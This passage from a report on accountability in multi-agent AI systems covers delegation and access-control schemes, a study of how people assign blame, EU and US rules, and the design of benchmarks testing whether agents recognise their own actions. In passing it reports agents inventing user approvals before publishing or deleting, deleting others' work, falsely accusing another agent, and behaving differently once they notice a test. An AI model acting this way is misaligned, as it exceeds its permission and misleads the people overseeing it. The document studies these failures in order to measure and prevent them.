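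Proposals from late 2026 address parts of this problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several, including VERA, which represents delegation as a graph. Under VERA, if two orchestrators share a subagent and one withdraws its permission, the subagent keeps its access as long as an independent path of authorisation remains. Another scheme ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation, so an agent can't use approval for one deletion to carry out another.

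*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent against the same record of authority that an organisation keeps for its human staff. It also handles limits that several agents share. Suppose the user lets A and B spend up to £500 per purchase and £800 in total. If both check the balance at the same moment and each spends £500, both purchases pass the check but together exceed the £800 limit. The protocol's software reserves the money before it issues a single-use credential, so the later request fails.

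These credentials are evidence of who had authority, which helps to decide who must answer for how they used it. But a credential doesn't show that an action was sensible. If the user had carelessly given the orchestrator permission to delete live orders, B's token could have been valid in every field, and the log would record the mistaken deletion as fully authorised.

### How people divide the blame

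In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) measured how ordinary people in the UK and US assign causation and blame. Participants read a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100. In one version, the AI was a single system. In another, a language model planned the theft and directed an "agentic tool" to carry it out, much as an orchestrator directs a subagent.

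| Party | Causation, single AI | Blame, single AI | Causation, divided AI | Blame, divided AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50.9 | 49.7 | 25.0 | 28.2 |
| AI system | 79.5 | 73.7 | – | – |
| Language model | – | – | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Agentic tool | – | – | 78.4 | 79.3 |

People put more blame on the part of the AI that acted than on the part that planned. They also blamed the user much less when the AI had two parts, although the user had done the same thing. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. Total blame rose from 123 points to 177, while the user's share fell from 40% to 16%.

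The two versions had different participants, recruited for different studies, and ratings vary between groups. An earlier group that read the single-AI story gave the user lower ratings, 42.2 for causation and 45.0 for blame, but the drop from those figures is still large.

The user was still blamed after telling the AI to hack the accounts. Blame for the user was 86.7 with a single AI and 92.9 with a divided one, and the division had no significant effect. In a further study, adding a developer who had neglected safety testing reduced the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

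These are opinions about a short invented story, and a court would have more evidence and different rules. But they suggest that a company could change whom the public blames for a failure just by describing its product as a team of agents. They also suggest that people would tend to blame B more than the orchestrator, even when the orchestrator made the plan.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how the system worked to a degree appropriate to its purpose. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use such systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

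High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and education, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products. A coding assistant wouldn't normally count, but a team of agents that ranks job applicants probably would. Article 12 doesn't mention orchestrators or subagents, so it is unclear whether a log that identifies only the session is detailed enough.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

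Keeping a log is separate from paying for damage. Shapira and colleagues cite legal scholars who think developers could be liable for defective AI products, or have to give up profits they made unjustly at others' expense. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation without proving negligence. But the shop couldn't use it to recover its lost orders, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes.

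In the United States, the main official work on agents' identity is voluntary. NIST, the federal standards agency, recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. In February 2026, the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could do this with existing standards such as OAuth. It sought comments on some of the questions this example raises, such as how to handle delegation and how to trace an agent's action back to a human's authorisation. It did not cover agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST received over 600 responses and is planning a demonstration project, according to the notice for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

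### Could an agent itself be answerable?

Some lawmakers and scholars think agents should have legal duties of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing damage they cause. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, makes a more limited proposal. It argues that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders.

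The case for placing a legal duty on B is strongest when no person intended or could have foreseen the harm. If B broke the law on its own initiative, a court that can examine only human conduct might find that nobody did anything wrong. A duty on B would at least make it possible to call B's action unlawful, and would give developers a standard to build towards. Participants in the blame study also seem to think an AI can deserve blame, though they gave it 47 points, compared with 87 for a human who carried out the same criminal instruction.

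Opponents want responsibility to stay with people and companies. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in a 2017 article, *Of, for, and by the People*, that artificial legal persons could shield the humans behind them. A company could assign its riskiest work to a subagent that owns nothing and has no reason to fear a penalty. Supporters can reply that the law could require insurance for each agent, but a person or company would still have to pay for it.

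It is also unclear what a court would penalise. B's run may have ended before anyone noticed the missing orders. Retraining or withdrawing the model would affect the orchestrator, A and every other customer's agents, which had no part in the deletion. Shapira and colleagues also raise a practical objection to law-following agents. Whether an action is legal often depends on who is acting and for whom, and the agents they studied couldn't reliably determine this.

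An agent outside their experiment had already accused Ash of stealing a credential. It put Ash on a list of "arrests" after Ash posted about resetting its email. But the credential was a password that a researcher had made up, and she had shared it with Ash herself and asked Ash to delete it. The accuser had apparently judged the case from Ash's own description of what happened.

The opponents have the better argument about liability, since every proposal for making an agent pay ends with a person or company paying. Answerability is different, because it is useful to ask an agent what it did and why, and developers can train and test agents to answer truthfully. B's explanation could help the user find the tool's dangerous default. But the user would have to check that explanation against the log, and would still have to give the shop's managers an explanation of their own.

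## Testing whether an agent knows which actions are its own

No published benchmark appears to test whether agents in an orchestrated system can identify their own messages, side effects and role. Existing tests cover parts of this ability, and most involve only one agent.

### What existing tests cover

Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested whether one copy of a model would mistake another copy's assignment for its own. Each copy had a private card about choosing a delivery service. In one example, Theta's card assigned reliability as the priority, while Lambda's assigned speed and listed a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu let Theta read the internal results that Lambda had stored directly, without a message from Lambda. Theta then gave the right surcharge every time, so the information had arrived. But when Xu asked which priority Theta's own card had assigned, Theta named Lambda's in 49%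 of answers with both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, compared with none when it couldn't read Lambda's results.

A model also tracks each token's position in its context, and Lambda's results at first had the same positions as Theta's own. When Xu moved them to the positions just before Theta's, the error rate fell to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Even then, Qwen couldn't reliably tell its own priority from Lambda's, and named both correctly in only 11% of episodes. When Lambda sent a signed text message instead, neither model made the mistake. Current coding products pass text between agents, so the 49% doesn't apply to them directly.

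*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether models identify messages as their own. The researchers put the same short text under the assistant, user or system tag and asked 25 openly available models who had written it. Only seven claimed the text noticeably more often under the assistant tag than under the others. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 under the assistant tag and at most 0.07 under the others. Because the researchers supplied all the texts, the test shows whether a model uses the tag, not whether it recognises its own work.

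Other tests address the problem less directly. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask a model which of two passages it is more likely to have written. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tests whether an agent remembers who said what in a group conversation. In one failure, the agent's memory software retrieved three posts by another user but missed the request from the user who was asking.

For side effects, Tan and colleagues plant edits in an agent's files but attribute them to the user in the accompanying message. The TraceElephant benchmark by Chen and colleagues uses an outside judge to identify the agent responsible for a failure. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) ask the agents themselves which part of the system caused a fault, but the part that caused a fault can differ from the one that took an action.

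### Building a test from the reverted file

A sound test needs an answer key that doesn't depend on any agent's memory, and the harness's record of tool calls can supply one.

Researchers could run many sessions in the invented repository in which the timeout goes from 60 back to 30 at the same point. The orchestrator would restore the old value in a third of the sessions, B in another third, and a program playing the user in the rest. The instructions would have to be the same in every session so that they don't reveal who restored the value. For example, they could always say that somebody may try the old value.

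The orchestrator has to make its own edits during the test. Copying finished edits into its history would be easier, but the test could then miss mistakes that agents make about actions they really took. Khullar and colleagues found a similar effect, in which models' leniency towards their own code mostly disappeared when someone else had supplied the code.

The researchers can then change one feature of the session at a time.

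One test changes only the label on B's report. The report always contains the sentence "I put the settings file back the way it was," but it arrives with a header naming B, with no header, or under the user tag. If the orchestrator's answer changes with the label, the orchestrator is relying on the label. The researchers should score sessions with false labels separately, because an agent that trusts a false label has a good reason for its wrong answer. Those sessions show which clues the agent uses, not how well it would do with an accurate harness.

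In one condition, agents A and B are copies of the orchestrator's model, and in another they run on different models. If the orchestrator can tell which actions are its own only when the models differ, it is probably recognising writing style.

After the file is changed, the researchers ask the agent who changed it, either immediately, after an hour of other work, or after the same amount of work plus a compaction. They also save the compaction summary. If the summary doesn't include who restored the value, "I can't tell" may be the best answer, so the test has to allow it. The test should also record whether the agent checks a log before answering.

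Each agent should answer before it sees the others' answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had a team of twelve trading agents assess themselves and then vote on the source of a planted fault. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, the team's accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with two of the three models. The agents had converged on blaming one agent whose data contained an obvious but harmless oddity.

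Researchers also need to check the edits they plant. Tan and colleagues kept an edit only if it didn't solve the task alone, the correct repair alone did, and the two together failed, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring the edit. Across nine models, the planted edits lowered the task success rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the planted code. In 6.4% of the runs, no planted edit changed the files, so researchers also have to confirm that each edit took effect.

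Real failures can suggest test cases. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a Kimi Code run in which a deadline stopped 18 of 20 subagents. Five of the 18 had already written source files but had not reported back. A tester could give an orchestrator similar files that no report mentions and ask where they came from.

To test whether B knows its role, researchers could adapt Xu's questions and ask B what task it received, what it is working on now, and what A's task is. The answers can conflict. After Xu moved Lambda's results, Llama said it was using its own priority in 94% of answers, yet it still named Lambda's priority as the one on its card in 43%. The test should ask only about things the agent could have learned. For example, the workers in the invisible-orchestrator experiment couldn't have named a coordinator that their prompts concealed.

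### Scoring what the agent does next

An agent may correctly identify its own messages when asked, yet still confuse them with someone else's when it acts. Li, Li and colleagues tested this with a number-guessing game in which the model is never asked who wrote a message. In one message, the writer says they have chosen the secret number. If that message is under the assistant tag, the model should reply "Go ahead" and wait for a guess, and if it is under the user tag, the model should guess. Two models that recognised their own messages when asked, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, failed to distinguish the two cases in a short trial of the game.

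For the reverted file, the researchers could compare the orchestrator's next steps with the harness's record:

| Who restored the value | A sensible next step | A sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator | Set it to 60 again and say that it had left the old value in place | Tell the user that B changed it |
| B | Ask B why before changing it | Tell the user "I reverted the file" |
| The user | Leave it, or ask the user | Overwrite it as a leftover from its own debugging |

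Researchers have to compare sessions that differ only in who made an edit, and see whether the orchestrator's behaviour changes accordingly. One session isn't enough, because an orchestrator that overwrites the user's value may know the value is the user's and simply think it's wrong.

Asking "did you change this file?" could also prompt the orchestrator to check something it would otherwise have ignored. The harness can avoid this by copying the session just before the question, then asking one copy and letting the other continue without the question. Researchers should run each copy several times.

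### Clues that give the answer away

An agent can score well without knowing anything about its own actions if some other clue predicts the answer.

Style is the most obvious clue to which agent took an action, and using copies of one model removes most differences in style. Success is another clue, since some models tend to attribute successful work to themselves. Researchers can make this clue useless by ensuring that each agent's edits succeed equally often.

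Formatting is easier to overlook. Qwen3.8-27B's template normally adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. When Li, Li and colleagues left this block out, the model's probability of claiming its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When the model could reason before answering, it still claimed 63% of them. So its high score without reasoning depended heavily on a block that the software added.

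An action's position in the log can also reveal who took it, for example if the orchestrator always acts first. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 openly available models and found that position strongly affects how they treat conflicting instructions. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, the range was only 23% to 63%. The study measured which instruction a model obeys, not who it thinks wrote it, but a model could also use position to guess who took an action.

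Laddha and colleagues kept the words of each instruction the same and varied its position, role tag and written label separately. An authorship test can do the same by changing which agent acts first. It should also vary the order of the answer options, as Ranjan and colleagues did in their reality-monitoring study. It also helps to compare the agent with a simple program that is given only the position of each action. If the program scores as well as the agent, the test provides no evidence that the agent knows anything beyond position.

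The hardest problem to remove is that an agent may realise it is being tested and become more careful than usual. Models can be good at noticing this. AwarenessBench covers 15 abilities, and the only one on which the median model outperformed the human participants was judging whether a text comes from an evaluation, from training or from ordinary use.

Researchers can make it less likely that an agent notices a test by hiding the test in ordinary work and scoring behaviour before asking questions. They can also report separately on sessions in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test. Discarding those sessions would be a mistake, because agents that notice a test may also keep better track of their actions. An agent might also suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

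### Why accuracy is not enough

In the test by Bai and colleagues, always answering "no" would have beaten the average model. GPT-5, Grok 4 and the DeepSeek and Qwen models almost never said a text was their own, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts. An accuracy score alone doesn't show whether a model tends to disown its own texts or claim texts it didn't write.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures them separately. It starts from two rates:

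- The hit rate *H* is the share of its own actions that the agent claims. The rest are disowned.
- The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of other agents' actions that it claims. These are cases of over-claiming.

The theory assumes that each action gives the agent some amount of evidence that the action is its own. The amounts follow one bell curve for its own actions and another, of the same width, for everyone else's. The agent claims any action whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe its performance:

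*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is about 1.28 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28. The sensitivity *d'* is the distance between the two curves, which is zero if the agent can't tell its own actions from others' at all. The criterion *c* is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. The agent claims actions readily if *c* is negative and reluctantly if it is positive.

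Suppose researchers test two agents on equal numbers of their own and others' actions.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own actions claimed (*H*) | 90% | 60% |
| Others' actions claimed (*F*) | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.51 | +0.51 |

Two agents can be equally accurate, and equally good at telling their own actions from others, but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each agent judges 100 actions it took and 100 it didn't. The first disowns 10 of its own actions and claims 40 that aren't its own, while the second disowns 40 and claims 10.

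Accuracy also depends on the mix of actions. If only a tenth of the actions in a log are the agent's own, the first agent's accuracy falls to 63% and the second's rises to 87%, although neither agent has changed. Only 20% of the actions that the first agent labels as its own really are, compared with 40% for the second. Each agent's *d'* and *c* stay the same.

These measures can reveal problems that are hard to see in an average. In the reality-monitoring study, for example, Gemma 3 12B had a *d'* of about −0.95 on the shorter lists when it received feedback. A value that far below zero shows that the model picked up some information about the source but used it in reverse.

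An agent can have a *c* of zero and still make many false claims. For example, one that claimed half of all actions at random would have a *d'* and *c* of zero, but would claim half of the actions that weren't its own. If an agent claims every one of its own actions, *z*(*H*) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of claims and 1 to the number of actions before calculating each rate.

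Both numbers also combine A, B and the user into one category, "not me". An orchestrator would be scored as correct if it said it didn't restore the timeout but blamed the user for B's edit. Researchers should therefore also publish a table showing whom the agent named as the author of each party's actions.

### Which mistake costs more

The harm from a mistake depends on what the agent does with its answer. An agent that may delete only its own temporary files could destroy another agent's work if it mistakes that agent's files for its own. One user complained that Codex removed changes it hadn't made. An agent that does this could undo its own repair if it fails to recognize the repair as its own.

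Suppose each disowned action does 1 unit of harm and each over-claimed action does 5. With 100 actions of each kind, the first agent's mistakes do 10 + 5 × 40 = 210 units of harm, and the second's do 40 + 5 × 10 = 90. If disowning is five times as harmful instead, the totals are reversed.

An agent that reports its own mistakes to the user should rarely disown an action, because doing so may lead the user to look for the fault in the wrong place. The invented approvals in Claude Code are a more serious form of disowning, because they can lead an agent to publish or delete something without permission. Over-claiming does more harm where agents receive credit or rewards for their work, because the agent that over-claims takes what another agent earned.

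A developer can try to shift an agent's criterion through its instructions, for example by telling it to claim an edit only if it can find the tool call. This may reduce over-claiming, but it could also make the agent disown more of its own edits after a compaction. Reducing both errors requires giving the agent better evidence, such as a record from the harness of which run last changed the file.

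### How many trials a rare failure needs

An invented approval may occur in only a tiny share of sessions, so a small test would probably miss it. If each session independently has a probability *p* of a failure, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*.

| True failure rate | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing one failure |
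|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same rule, if 300 sessions produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Comparing two designs takes many more sessions. If a new label reduced failures from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 sessions with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

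Realistic sessions are expensive. The 2,124 runs in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* cost $20,780, or about $10 each, even though half used no subagents. At that price, 2,995 sessions would cost about $30,000. Laddha and colleagues could collect almost 1.9 million replies partly because each trial needed only one reply from an openly available model.

Extra questions in the same session add less information than independent questions would, because one bad summary can cause many wrong answers. If each session has *m* questions and the correlation between answers in a session is *r*, then *n* questions give about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] independent ones. With 20 questions per session and a correlation of 0.2, 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 625 independent ones.

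Researchers can save money by recreating the conditions in which failures seem most likely. To test for invented approvals, they could have a subagent's notice arrive just after the orchestrator has asked the user a question. Saving that moment and letting the model continue from it a thousand times would give a good estimate of how often it invents an approval there. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, they would also need many different saved moments and a count of how often such moments occur in real sessions.
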